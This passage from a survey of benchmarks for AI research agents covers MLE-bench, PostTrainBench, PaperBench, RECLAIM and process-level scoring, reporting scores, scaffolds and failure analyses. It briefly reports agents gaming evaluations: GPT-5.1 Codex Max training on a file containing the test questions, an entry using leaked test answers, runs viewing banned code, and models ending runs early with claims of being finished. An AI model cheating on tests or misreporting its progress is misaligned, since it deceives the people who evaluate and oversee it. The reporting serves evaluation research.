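where $G$ is the program's score on a scale from the worst to the best so far, $t$ is its running time and $L$ is the time limit. A program that takes four times as long needs a score about 10% higher to rank equally. With this penalty, 19.5% of the programs MARS tried improved on the best one so far, compared with 16.1% without it.

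MARS also has the model compare each working program with the previous best, write down which change made the difference, and consult these lessons later. Removing this memory cut the medal rate sharply. The researchers checked 20 lessons by hand and judged 18 correct. The scaffold ensures that the model makes these diagnoses, so the strategy comes partly from outside the model, mainly as a set of habits, while the ideas and explanations still come from the model. Zou and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of search strategies on other research tasks.

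Agents also struggle to choose the final program. Any scaffold that keeps the program with the best validation score will sometimes keep one that scored well by luck, and a longer search produces more such programs. *AIRA2* (2026), from Meta, traced earlier agents' decline in long runs to noisy evaluation, not to memorised data. Its system used more consistent evaluation, parallel experiments and more flexible agents. On 30 of the competitions, it kept improving slightly in longer runs, beating an average of 81.5% of the human field at 24 hours and 83.1% at 72 hours.

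### Why the leaderboard needs footnotes

Excluding entries that exploited known flaws, the best medal rate on OpenAI's leaderboard rose from 17% in October 2024 to 44% a year later and 61% in February 2026. One flagged entry, Disarray, reached 77.8%, but its developers acknowledged that it used leaked test answers. OpenAI lists four competitions with such leaks. In one, agents must predict which online requests for free pizza succeeded, and a column in the data names the person who gave the pizza. Together, the four leaks could add at most about five percentage points to a medal rate, so they can't account for most of Disarray's score. OpenAI has postponed the repairs to the benchmark's second version so that existing scores stay comparable.

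Similar percentages can also come from different procedures. The system in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) won medals in 40.9% of the Lite competitions when it started from scratch, and in 77.3% after it had accumulated skills over several rounds. In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), the developers saw test grades between rounds and used them to guide their engineering. Their result therefore includes the effect of that feedback, and is weak evidence of how the agent would do in a competition it had never seen.

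*ScienceFlow* (2026) separately reports that its agent won a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 of the 75 competitions (72.0%) and in about 70% of competitions in an average single run. The agent wins medals in mostly the same competitions every time, so luck plays a much smaller part than it did for o1-preview in 2024, when extra attempts made a large difference.

### Pro² Agent: a stronger model directs a lighter one

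As of November 2026, Pro² Agent, a system from Google and Johns Hopkins University, had the highest medal rate on the full benchmark without test-set feedback. It reached 76.0% with 48 hours per competition (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Pro2 Agent*). With the standard 24 hours it reached 70.7%, the same as AIBuildAI-2, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7. Pro² Agent used a single A100, a more powerful GPU than the A10 in OpenAI's setup.

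The extra day raised Pro² Agent's total from 53 medals to 57, but the agent was run only once at each time limit. MARS's results varied by about 2.6 points from run to run. If Pro² Agent's vary as much, two single runs would typically differ by three or four points by chance, so the extra day may have added less than the measured 5.3 points. Pro² Agent wins more bronze and silver medals than its rivals but fewer golds than some. An enlarged version of MARS won gold in 33.8% of attempts, compared with 25.3% for Pro² Agent in 48 hours.

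Pro² Agent assigns strategy and execution to different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the director, decides what to investigate, sets time budgets, and checks on the work every ten steps. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a lighter model, writes and debugs the code. A second copy of Flash reviews the code before any full experiment and rejects changes that would test two things at once.

The director keeps a written list, the Problem State, of what may be holding the score down. Each problem has evidence, possible remedies, and a confidence between 0 and 1 that each remedy will work. To choose the next experiment, the system divides this confidence by one more than the number of earlier attempts on the same problem. A remedy rated 0.8 for a problem already attempted three times gets a priority of 0.2, so a remedy rated 0.5 for an untried problem goes first. If the experiment improves the score by enough, the system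 keeps the change and raises its confidence in the remedy. Otherwise it undoes the change and lowers its confidence. It tunes the settings only after this phase, and it can't change the basic method while doing so.

In the competition on drawings of molecules, the director suspected that shrinking the images was erasing fine detail. Flash cropped the empty margins and used a higher resolution, which cut the average error from over 15 to 4.61. The director then turned to chemically impossible output. Restricting the output to valid molecules cut the error to 1.73, and the submission won bronze.

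Chen, Peng and colleagues tested the Problem State by removing parts of it on the 22 Lite competitions, with the same models throughout.

| Version | Medal rate of the first complete solution | Medal rate after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No Problem State, only code and scores | 10.6% | 56.1% |
| Problem State without supporting evidence | 47.0% | 77.3% |
| Problem State with evidence, never updated | 56.1% | 83.3% |
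| Full system | 57.6% | 89.4% |

The full system finished 33 points above the version that tracked only code and scores. Writing down a diagnosis, even without evidence, accounted for about 21 points. Adding evidence contributed another six, and updating the list after experiments contributed six more. On these tasks, most of the benefit of direction came from thinking about the problem before starting to code, and a smaller part came from changing course later.

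This is good evidence that explicit planning helps. It doesn't show that the planner has to be the stronger model, because none of these versions changes which model does which job. Testing that would require making Flash the director, or 3.1 Pro the coder, and keeping everything else the same. The system also searches the web for methods before it starts, and it could find a past winner's solution. MLE-bench's rules forbid agents to view such solutions, and the 2024 contamination tests wouldn't detect this because they test a model's memory.

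### PostTrainBench: more freedom to choose a method

Kaggle competitions have well-known kinds of solution. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to the work of an AI laboratory. The agent gets a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and has to train it to do well on one test. The benchmark uses four small base models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding, the use of software tools, creative writing and health advice. The agent has ten hours on one H100 GPU, with internet access but no starter code or training data. It may use any method except training on the test questions or substituting another model.

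The reference point is the official version of each model, which its developer trained with far more computing power. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to tests where official training made less difference.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 |
| Base models with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Best agent in the original study (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2 |
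| Fable 5, in later official results | 41.8 |
| Official versions | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' score, but adding a few examples to the prompt achieved most of that gain without any training. Base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, which is easy to fix. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach a score of about 30 mainly through such fixes and to need better methods to go higher. Fable 5 has since scored well above 30.

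Agents sometimes beat the official models on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scores 67%. The agent had only one test to prepare for, whereas Google was training a general assistant. The agent also repeatedly broke the rules on BFCL by training on a public file that was labelled as training data but contained the test questions. Rank and colleagues gave a run the base model's score whenever their automatic judge detected cheating, but they acknowledge that the judge can miss cases.

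The agents' training scripts show that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the correct attempts. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, always after supervised fine-tuning. Agents wrote up to ten versions of a script, but mostly changed the data and settings.

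This looks like the habit METR saw in 2024, when agents stuck with their first approach, but it may have been the right decision. The scripts show that agents rarely tested alternatives, but they don't show that the alternatives would have been better. Sonnet 4.6 used reinforcement learning the most and scored 16.4, well below Opus 4.6. In Pro² Agent's later work on the benchmark, supervised fine-tuning raised one model's score on school mathematics from 0% to 52.5%, and reinforcement learning added only four more points. On harder competition problems, a smaller model never found a correct answer, so reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reward.

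The agents' use of time is easier to fault. Most stopped well before ten hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. Claude Opus 4.5 checked the time repeatedly but still started a training run on 203,178 examples that a short calculation would have shown to need almost 15 hours. The run timed out after nearly six hours. The agent recovered by cutting the data to 20,000 examples, finishing a run, and using its last hour for a slightly larger one, which raised the model's coding score from 28.7% to 37.3%.

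As with MLE-bench, the scaffold affects scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7 in an open-source one. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that raised scores by adding structure to the agent's loop, such as a tree of alternative ways to prepare the training data.

### Choosing an approach when the metric is given

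If an agent wins a medal without leaked answers, its approach must have been good enough for a medal, regardless of its source. By this standard, the best systems of 2026 find an adequate approach in about three-quarters of the competitions. A missing medal is harder to interpret. In a contest on detecting breast cancer, Pro² Agent correctly identified that tiny lesions were being lost in small images, and higher resolution improved its score. It then moved to a larger network, which trained unstably, and its attempt to fix the problem ran over the time limit.

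A medal also doesn't show how much trial and error came before it. AIDE, for example, could try up to 500 programs in one MLE-bench run. The number of experiments an agent needs is more informative. On the Lite competitions, Pro² Agent had earned a medal in 63.6% of attempts by its third working solution, compared with 34.8% for MARS. This comparison still doesn't isolate how well the agents choose what to try, because the two systems use different models and Pro² Agent does more research before its first solution.

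For five of the hardest competitions, Chen, Peng and colleagues also listed the techniques in winning human solutions and counted how many the agent used. The agent used more of them with the Problem State, and solutions with more of them generally scored higher. This count measures how well an agent finds approaches that experts already know to be good, so an original idea would not add to it, even if it worked better.

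Chan and colleagues point out that Kaggle competitions come with a clear question, clean data and a fixed metric, whereas real research often involves working these out. Because the competition sets the question, an agent never has to decide whether to abandon it, though it may have to abandon an approach.

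## PaperBench: rebuilding published research from scratch

PaperBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. For each one, an agent has to write the code for the experiments, run them and obtain similar results, without looking at the original code. Unlike a Kaggle competition, a paper supplies the method, so PaperBench mainly tests execution.

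The agents of 2025 did badly on PaperBench, mostly in the steps after writing code. They wrote plausible code for a fair share of each paper, but they rarely got the experiments to run and almost never matched the published results.

### Twenty papers without their code

For *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) selected from papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had chosen for special presentation in 2024. They excluded papers that needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants, and those too vague to replicate. They approached 42 researchers whose papers qualified, and 20 agreed to help. Starace and colleagues estimate that replicating one of these papers takes an expert at least several days.

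The agent receives the paper, clarifications from its writers, internet access and a machine with one A10 GPU. OpenAI gave agents 12 hours in its main tests. The submission must include a script that runs every experiment. OpenAI then copies the submission to a clean machine and runs the script there, which helps separate real results from numbers the agent typed in.

The agent is not allowed to open the paper's original code or anyone else's replication of the paper. OpenAI searched the agents' logs for banned web addresses, found violations in 10 of 646 runs, and scored those runs zero. The search can't detect code that a model remembers from training. Starace and colleagues thought remembered code was unlikely to matter for the models they tested, since the papers were recent, but it is a bigger worry for later models.

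### A rubric with 8,316 requirements

Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric, which the agent never sees. The root is the replication of the whole paper, the branches are its main contributions, and the leaves are single requirements that a submission passes or fails. Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors corrected and approved it, which took weeks per paper.

| Kind of requirement | OpenAI's name | Number | What earns a pass |
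|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | Code Development | 3,674 | The source code appears to implement one part of the paper correctly |
| Code run | Execution | 4,076 | The script carried out one particular experiment |
| Results matched | Result Match | 566 | The output shows one particular finding from the paper |

OpenAI's use of "Execution" is narrow. All three kinds belong to execution in the wider sense that contrasts with strategy.

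A submission's results need to follow the paper's general trends within a reasonable margin. In principle, checking the results would be enough, because a submission that matches every result has replicated the paper. OpenAI added the other two kinds of requirement to give partial credit.

Every node has a weight that reflects its importance to the paper, whether or not it is hard to do. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it:

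$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a paper proposes a way to shrink neural networks. It compares the new method with an older one, then repeats the comparison on a second dataset. An agent's submission might get these grades:

| Branch | Requirement | Weight | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison (weight 3) | Code for the new method | 2 | 1 |
| | Code for the older method | 1 | 1 |
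| | Script trains and tests both | 1 | 0 |
| | New method is as accurate at half the size | 2 | 0 |
| Second dataset (weight 1) | Code for loading the data | 1 | 1 |
| | Script trains and tests both methods on it | 1 | 0 |
| | New method does as well here too | 2 | 0 |

The main comparison scores 3/6, or 0.5, and the second dataset scores 1/4, or 0.25. The whole submission scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25)/4, or about 44%, although the agent hasn't completed any experiments.

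The weights also make the order of work matter. An agent with time to finish only one branch gains 37.5 percentage points from the main comparison, but about 19 from the second dataset. It can't see the weights, so it has to guess from the paper which branch is worth more.

### How accurate is the judge?

Grading one submission by hand takes an expert tens of hours. OpenAI instead uses a language model, o3-mini, for about $66 per submission. For each requirement, the model reads the paper and the most relevant files, then marks the requirement pass or fail, with an explanation.

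To test the judge, people graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared their grades with the judge's. The judge's F1 score was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing gets 0.49. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of correct passes it found. The larger model o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper.

The judge's F1 was 0.94 for matched results, 0.82 for code run and 0.72 for code written. It is therefore least reliable on the code-writing requirements, which earn agents nearly all their points. Random mistakes should mostly cancel out over hundreds of requirements, but consistently accepting code that only looks right would raise every agent's score. The agents' near-zero scores for matched results are more reliable.

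### Code that didn't run

OpenAI ran each model three times on every paper in a simple scaffold called BasicAgent. It also tried three of the models in IterativeAgent, a version that doesn't let the model finish early. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Worker | Overall | Code written | Code run | Results matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
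| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 8.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| People, best of three (three papers only) | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 all scored 6% or less in BasicAgent.

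Judging by these numbers, written code carries roughly half the weight in a typical rubric. An agent could therefore score around 50% without running anything, and an overall score of 21% means much less than reproducing a fifth of the paper's results.

People's scores also fall steeply from left to right. Some of that is unavoidable, because a result can only match if the code is right and the run has finished. But the agents' scores fall proportionally more. People's score for running code was 28% of their score for writing it, compared with 17% for o1 with 36 hours and 5% for Claude in BasicAgent. This comparison is rough because the people attempted only three papers.

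The agents' final scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although OpenAI allowed 12 hours. Training and comparing several models would normally take much longer, so many scripts probably crashed, skipped experiments or ran them at a smaller scale.

Starace and colleagues conclude that the models could write plenty of code but had trouble integrating, testing and running it. This complicates the early view that agents code well but strategize poorly. Their execution looks much weaker on PaperBench, where they have to build everything, than on RE-Bench and MLE-bench, where they start with a working script or a clean dataset. Bad planning could still be part of the cause, if agents started their experiments too late.

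### People overtake o1 after a day

OpenAI recruited eight people who had passed a technical test and who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Starace and colleagues compared them with o1 on four of the 20 papers. These papers covered estimating the parameters of scientific simulations, training reinforcement-learning agents for tasks they haven't seen, making language models follow their prompts more closely, and adapting a trained model to unfamiliar data.

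People made three separate attempts at each paper, working on the papers they felt most confident about. They worked part-time for up to four weeks, with nearly the same instructions as the agents, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Most attempts used one A10 GPU, but four of the 12 used a more powerful A100. After the first week, OpenAI graded all three attempts at each paper and continued only the best one. Timesheets recorded the hours, including experiments that ran overnight.

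o1 worked on the same papers for 36 hours in IterativeAgent, three times each, and OpenAI graded its work at 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. It did most of its scoring in the first hour and improved little afterwards. The people scored low at first, perhaps because they were still reading, but kept improving and passed o1 after 24 hours. By 48 hours they averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1 at the end of its 36. These averages leave out the fourth paper because that person stopped at 24 hours.

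RE-Bench had a similar crossover, but METR calculated the human scores beyond eight hours by combining attempts by different people. On PaperBench the same person kept working on the same paper, so the rising curve is direct evidence that people can use a second day well.

The size of the final gap is less certain. The human score comes from the best of three people, while o1's is an average of three runs. In its 12-hour runs on the same three papers, o1 averaged 20.0% across all runs and 25.6% when only the best run on each paper was counted. A similar increase would raise its 36-hour score to about 32% and close more than a third of the gap. With only three papers, one unusually able person could also account for several points.

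### The scaffold that kept agents working

Starace and colleagues read some of the agents' logs to find out why they did so badly. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming either that it had finished or that it had hit a problem it couldn't solve. The models usually justified stopping by saying that the task called for only a partial replication. Their instructions were to prioritise, because they might not finish everything, but also to use all their time unless they had replicated the core of the paper.

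Starace and colleagues write that all the agents "failed to strategize about how best to replicate the paper" in the time they had. The researchers don't count how often this happened or describe what a good plan would have been, so the remark is an informed impression from the logs.

IterativeAgent, a scaffold introduced in PaperBench to keep models from stopping early, removes the command that ends a run and repeatedly asks the model to take just the next step. If the model replies without using a tool, the scaffold also reminds it to work on the most important parts first. o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%. Without these changes, o1 had scored only a little over half of what it could, at least partly because it ended runs early.

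Claude's score fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. It usually hadn't quit early before, so it had less to gain, and the new prompts seem to have worked poorly for it. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had blocked early stopping without changing the prompts.

Even when the agent kept working, it gained little from extra time. When OpenAI tripled o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36, its score rose by 1.6 points.

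A later workflow leaves less of the decision about when to stop to the model. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), the agent keeps a permanent record of each target result, its assumptions, its runs and its evidence. It can mark a result as matched only when the evidence passes a set of checks. All twelve test runs were complete by the workflow's own standard, not an outside judge's.

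### What is left to decide when the paper supplies the idea

Replication makes it much easier to judge when a result is good enough, because the paper gives the expected results as well as the method. If a replication gets 71% accuracy where the paper reports 79%, something is probably wrong. Someone testing a new idea wouldn't know whether 71% was due to a bug or was how well the idea actually works.

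The worker still has to choose an order of work, such as writing all the code before running it, or getting one small experiment working from start to finish and building out from there. Writing all the code first would produce scores like Claude's, 35% for code written and 2% for code run, if time ran out or the pieces didn't fit together. The order matters especially for a paper on neural networks that solve differential equations, because 1,815 of its 1,963 requirements are checks that particular runs took place.

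The worker also has to decide what to cut. Suppose a paper tests its method on five datasets, with ten random seeds for each, and the worker has one GPU for 12 hours. Dropping two datasets loses all the rubric points for them. Shortening every run keeps all five datasets but may spoil all the results. Using fewer seeds often does the least damage, unless the paper's finding is too small to distinguish from noise with fewer runs.

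Papers have gaps too, such as a missing learning rate or unclear data preparation steps. The worker can try a standard value, look for a related paper, or use compute to search for a setting that works. OpenAI made this easier by excluding vague papers and supplying clarifications, so PaperBench probably requires less guesswork than an ordinary replication. A wrong guess may not show up until an experiment ends hours later, when it looks much like a coding mistake.

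Replication therefore does test strategy, mainly how well an agent uses its time and revises its plans. But an agent could get a perfect score without having a good research idea.

Some other benchmarks let agents choose their own approach. *NatureBench* (2026) takes problems from papers in Nature-family journals and requires agents to match the published results using their own methods. The paper also describes FIRE-Bench, which gives agents a broad question from a paper and tests whether they can rediscover the finding.

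### Scores in 2026

OpenAI has used a ten-paper version of PaperBench to test its own models. In December 2025, it reported that GPT-5.2-Codex did better on this version than any earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, published in February 2026, no longer included PaperBench in the corresponding tests.

In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report results on all 20 papers. They compared OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with their own scaffold AiScientist and the two scaffolds from 2025.

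| Scaffold | Model | Score | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 29.5% | $33.05 |
| AiScientist | GLM-5 | 33.7% | $12.20 |
| AiScientist | Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | $15.67 |
| BasicAgent | GLM-5 | 22.6% | $4.90 |
| IterativeAgent | GLM-5 | 22.4% | $54.90 |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 scores, because the agents had 24 hours, a different GPU and a different judge, GPT-5.4. On the three papers in the human comparison, Codex averaged 33.1% and AiScientist with Gemini 3 Flash averaged 33.9%. The best people scored 41.4%, but they had twice as long.

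Even so, agents seem to have improved less on PaperBench than on RE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on almost every run. One likely reason is that an agent on PaperBench can't check its score and has to work out for itself what is missing. The papers also vary a lot in difficulty. Every system that Chen and colleagues tested scored below 11% on two of the reinforcement-learning papers, while scores on several others passed 50%.

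Early stopping no longer seems to be the main problem, at least for GLM-5. IterativeAgent cost 11 times as much as BasicAgent with this model and scored no better. AiScientist did improve the score. Its coordinator assigns reading, prioritising, coding and experiments to specialist agents, which all record their work in shared files. Without the shared files, the score dropped by 6.4 points, which suggests that agents struggle with long projects partly because they lose track of what they have learned.

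Chen and colleagues also compared AiScientist's runs on papers where it scored high with its runs on papers where it scored low. In the high-scoring runs, it used a larger share of its steps for checking and a smaller share for experiments. Careful checking may have caused the higher scores, but easier papers would also leave more time for checking.

### RECLAIM: one result from each of 100 papers

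*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents can reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Before any agent started, the researchers set a target result, an acceptable margin of error and a budget of GPU time for each paper. One target is 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images. The agent is given the target but has to work out from the paper which experiment produces it.

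PaperBench withholds the original code from every agent, while RECLAIM lets the agent use whatever was released with each paper and sorts the papers into three tiers by what was released.

| Tier | Released material | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| Retrain | Code and data | 33 | 27% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
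| Reimplement | Data only | 33 | 15% (Muse Spark 1.2) |

Four agents tried each paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the attempts from the logs and output files, ignoring the agents' own claims of success. Human graders scored the same attempts without seeing the model's grades, and its grades agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82.

The low rate in the Run tier is surprising because those agents had everything they needed. Agents also rerun released code in CORE-Bench, an older benchmark that recent models have nearly solved, but it includes only papers whose code is known to work. RECLAIM's agents had to make other people's software run on an unfamiliar computer and then choose the right files and settings.

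Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model label the main reason for each failure. In 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but missed the target. Another 55 ended in installation problems or crashes before any result. In 63, the agent rewrote the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers, and in 46 it ran the wrong experiment. The 109 attempts in these last two groups look more like failures of judgment than of coding. In another 38, the agent measured the wrong released file. The two strongest agents made unchecked rewrites less often than the two weakest, but they measured the wrong file at least as often.

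Lack of compute explains very little of the failure. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their GPU budget, and agents in open-ended projects have left budgets unused too. The four agents each attempted the 12 papers with the largest budgets, 96 hours on an H100 GPU. Across those 48 attempts, they used 6% of the available time and succeeded once. Using more of the budget wouldn't have fixed a misunderstood method, but it would have allowed the checks that many agents skipped. Successful agents typically tested a rebuilt component against a figure in the paper before starting a compute-intensive run.

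Because of the cost, Salunkhe and colleagues didn't test any agents built on Claude, GPT or Gemini models, so the strongest agents might do much better. They also had no people attempt the same tasks, so some of the 76 near misses could come from chance, different hardware or errors in the papers. For a rough human comparison, they cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the original code. The best agent in the Reimplement tier reached 15%, but the earlier effort followed different rules and didn't have RECLAIM's fixed budgets.

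## Studies that score each stage of an agent's attempt

RECLAIM labels each failed attempt with one main reason, but a long attempt usually goes wrong in several places, and even a successful one may include wasted hours. Some studies therefore score each stage of an attempt, checking, for example, whether the agent found a good approach early, whether its code ran, and what it did after a bad result.

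In *Beyond Final Scores*, published in August 2026, Li and colleagues scored these steps in 756 long runs. Every model scored high for execution and much lower for what the paper calls solution framing, which fits the early picture of agents that execute well but have poor strategy. However, much of that gap comes from how the paper calculates the two scores, and some of its other findings are more reliable.

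### Seven models on 36 tasks

The 36 tasks come from AutoLab, an existing benchmark. In 15 of them, the agent speeds up ordinary software, such as a sorting program. Ten are puzzles, seven involve developing a machine-learning model, and four involve writing faster GPU code in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Each task starts from a program that works but performs poorly. An automatic scorer rates the agent's submission from 0 to 1, on a scale that depends on the starting program and an expert's solution.

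Seven models attempted every task three times, with 2 to 12 hours per task. All ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, between June and 10 July 2026. Using the models cost about $100,000.

The agents had to save a version of their work in every round, with a note on what they were trying and why. Li and colleagues ran the automatic scorer on the saved versions and calculated three measures from the scores and logs, without using a language model to judge the process.

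### How the three measures work

*Solution framing* rewards an agent for reaching a high score early. Let $h_i$ be the best score among the first $i$ saved versions, including the starting program. Li and colleagues average it over 20 versions in three blocks:

$$C_1 = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h_i + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=6}^{10} h_i + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=11}^{20} h_i\right)$$

If a run has fewer than 20 versions, its best score fills the remaining places.

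*Execution* is the average credit for each of the $n$ versions after the starting program:

$$C_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} g_i\, d(b_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if the version runs and gives correct results, and 0 otherwise. The discount $d$ depends on $b_i$, the number of failed attempts to compile the code before that version. It is 1 for no failures, 0.85 for one, 0.70 for two, 0.60 for three, and 0.50 for four or more.

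*Feedback control* combines keeping gains with repairing setbacks. Retention, $A$, is the final score divided by the highest score in the run. A setback is a drop of more than 0.01 between versions. Its recovery credit is

$$q = \frac{\rho}{L}\, D$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the lost score that the agent regains, $L$ is the number of versions this takes, and $D$ is a discount of up to half for extra trials between saved versions. The feedback score is the average of $A$ and the mean recovery credit. A run without setbacks simply scores $A$.

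Suppose an agent starts with a slow sorting program that scores 0 and saves five new versions, which score 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The best score so far is 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 in the first block, an average of 0.44, and 0.7 throughout the other two, so the framing score is (0.44 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3, or 0.61. All five versions work, but the third took two tries to compile, so it gets 0.85 execution credit while the others get full credit, for an average of 0.97. The agent finished with its best version, so its retention is 1, but it took two versions to recover from the drop to 0.2, so its recovery credit is 0.5. This gives it a feedback score of 0.75.

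### Do the scores show strong execution and weak strategy?

These are the lowest and highest averages among the seven models:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Solution framing | 0.473 | 0.612 |
| Execution | 0.880 | 0.967 |
| Feedback control | 0.772 | 0.928 |

Every model scored much higher on execution than on framing, but the two scales aren't comparable. The agent in the sorting example made good progress, recovered from a bad change and submitted its best version, but it still scored 0.61 for framing and 0.97 for execution. Those scores are almost exactly the averages of Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in the study. Even an agent that reached a perfect score with its first change would get only 0.93 for framing, because the starting program takes up one of the 20 places.

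The framing measure also depends heavily on coding. If a better programmer had made the same choices in the sorting example and got 20% more out of each version, the framing score would have risen by 20%, to about 0.74. The execution score wouldn't have changed, because any version that works gets full credit, even if its settings are badly chosen. Skill at tuning therefore raises the framing score rather than the execution score.

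The framing score is close to a rescaled final score. Li and colleagues report both for four models, and for each one the framing score is between 83% and 85% of the average final score. It therefore adds little information about strategy beyond what the final score provides. Separating strategy from execution requires holding the coding constant, as TasteVal does.

Comparing models on a single measure is safer. Judging by the execution scores, all seven models nearly always produced working code on these tasks, so broken code explains little of the difference between most of them. Working code is only part of good execution, but this is a clear change from 2024, when many submissions on MLE-bench were invalid.

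GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar average final scores, 0.663 and 0.652, but differed in which stages they did well. Both scored 0.555 for framing. GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution, 0.958 to 0.889, and had build errors in under 1% of rounds, compared with 18% for Gemini. Gemini scored higher on feedback control, 0.920 to 0.858, but this doesn't show that it was better at using feedback. It saved only 2.5 versions per run, compared with 10.1 for GPT-5.5, so there were few chances for a setback. When setbacks happened, GPT-5.5 received nearly twice as much recovery credit. Li and colleagues warn that a short run can get a high feedback score without showing any ability to recover.

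The first version Gemini produced typically reached 84% of its eventual best score, compared with 45% for GPT-5.5. Gemini then stopped, while GPT-5.5 improved over many rounds. Gemini averaged only 66 minutes per task and GPT-5.5 only 70, although they had at least two hours for every task and instructions to keep looking for improvements. Agents also stopped early on PaperBench and PostTrainBench, so stopping early is better evidence of weak strategy than the framing score is.

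### GPU code and model development

The kind of task also affected where agents had trouble. Averaged over the seven models, the CUDA tasks had the lowest scores for both framing (0.370) and execution (0.850), but a high score for feedback control (0.924). Agents found it hard to write fast GPU code, but usually kept it once they had it. Difficult coding could explain both low scores, so they aren't good evidence that agents chose the wrong optimisations.

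Model-development tasks had the highest execution score (0.985) and the lowest feedback score (0.743). The code nearly always ran, but agents often failed to keep or rebuild their gains. One likely reason is that training results vary by chance, which makes it easy to mistake a lucky result for progress.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made this mistake in a task where it had to choose training examples that would make a small model better at following instructions. After training on an early selection, the small model got 52% of 50 test questions right, compared with 48% before training. The standard error was about seven percentage points, so the difference meant very little. The agent's code had worked, but the agent treated the gain as real and spent the next six rounds trying to match or beat it. It eventually switched to the full set of 541 questions and found that training had made the model worse.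 Its best option was to train on eight examples, which left the model about as good as before.

### Average runs and best runs

The models differed more in their average runs than in their best ones.

| Model | Average of three runs | Best of three runs | Saved versions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 11.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 10.1 |
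| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 | 5.2 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | 4.9 |

The gap between the top and bottom models is 0.237 for average runs but 0.122 for best runs. Li and colleagues conclude that the models differ more in reliability than in peak ability. This finding depends partly on best-of-k scoring, which raises the scores of erratic models most, but not on the study's three process measures.

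DeepSeek is the clearest case of a model that found good solutions and lost them. The best version in each of its runs averaged 0.623, higher than Kimi's or LongCat's, but its final scores were the lowest. It kept only about 80% of its highest score, while every other model kept at least 93%. An agent can avoid this loss by restoring its best version before it submits, which doesn't require better ideas.

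### Erasing an agent's experience

Over several hours, an agent learns which ideas failed and which settings worked. Li and colleagues tested how much this experience helps by splitting runs near their midpoint into two continuations. One agent carried on as normal, while the other started with the same program but without the conversation history, saved notes or code comments. The researchers compared the next version each agent saved across 32 tasks.

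Experience raised the average score of the next version for six of the seven models. LongCat gained the most, 0.145, while Opus 4.7 gained only 0.036. Kimi's average fell by 0.013, mainly because a few of its unfinished versions scored zero, but experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on ten.

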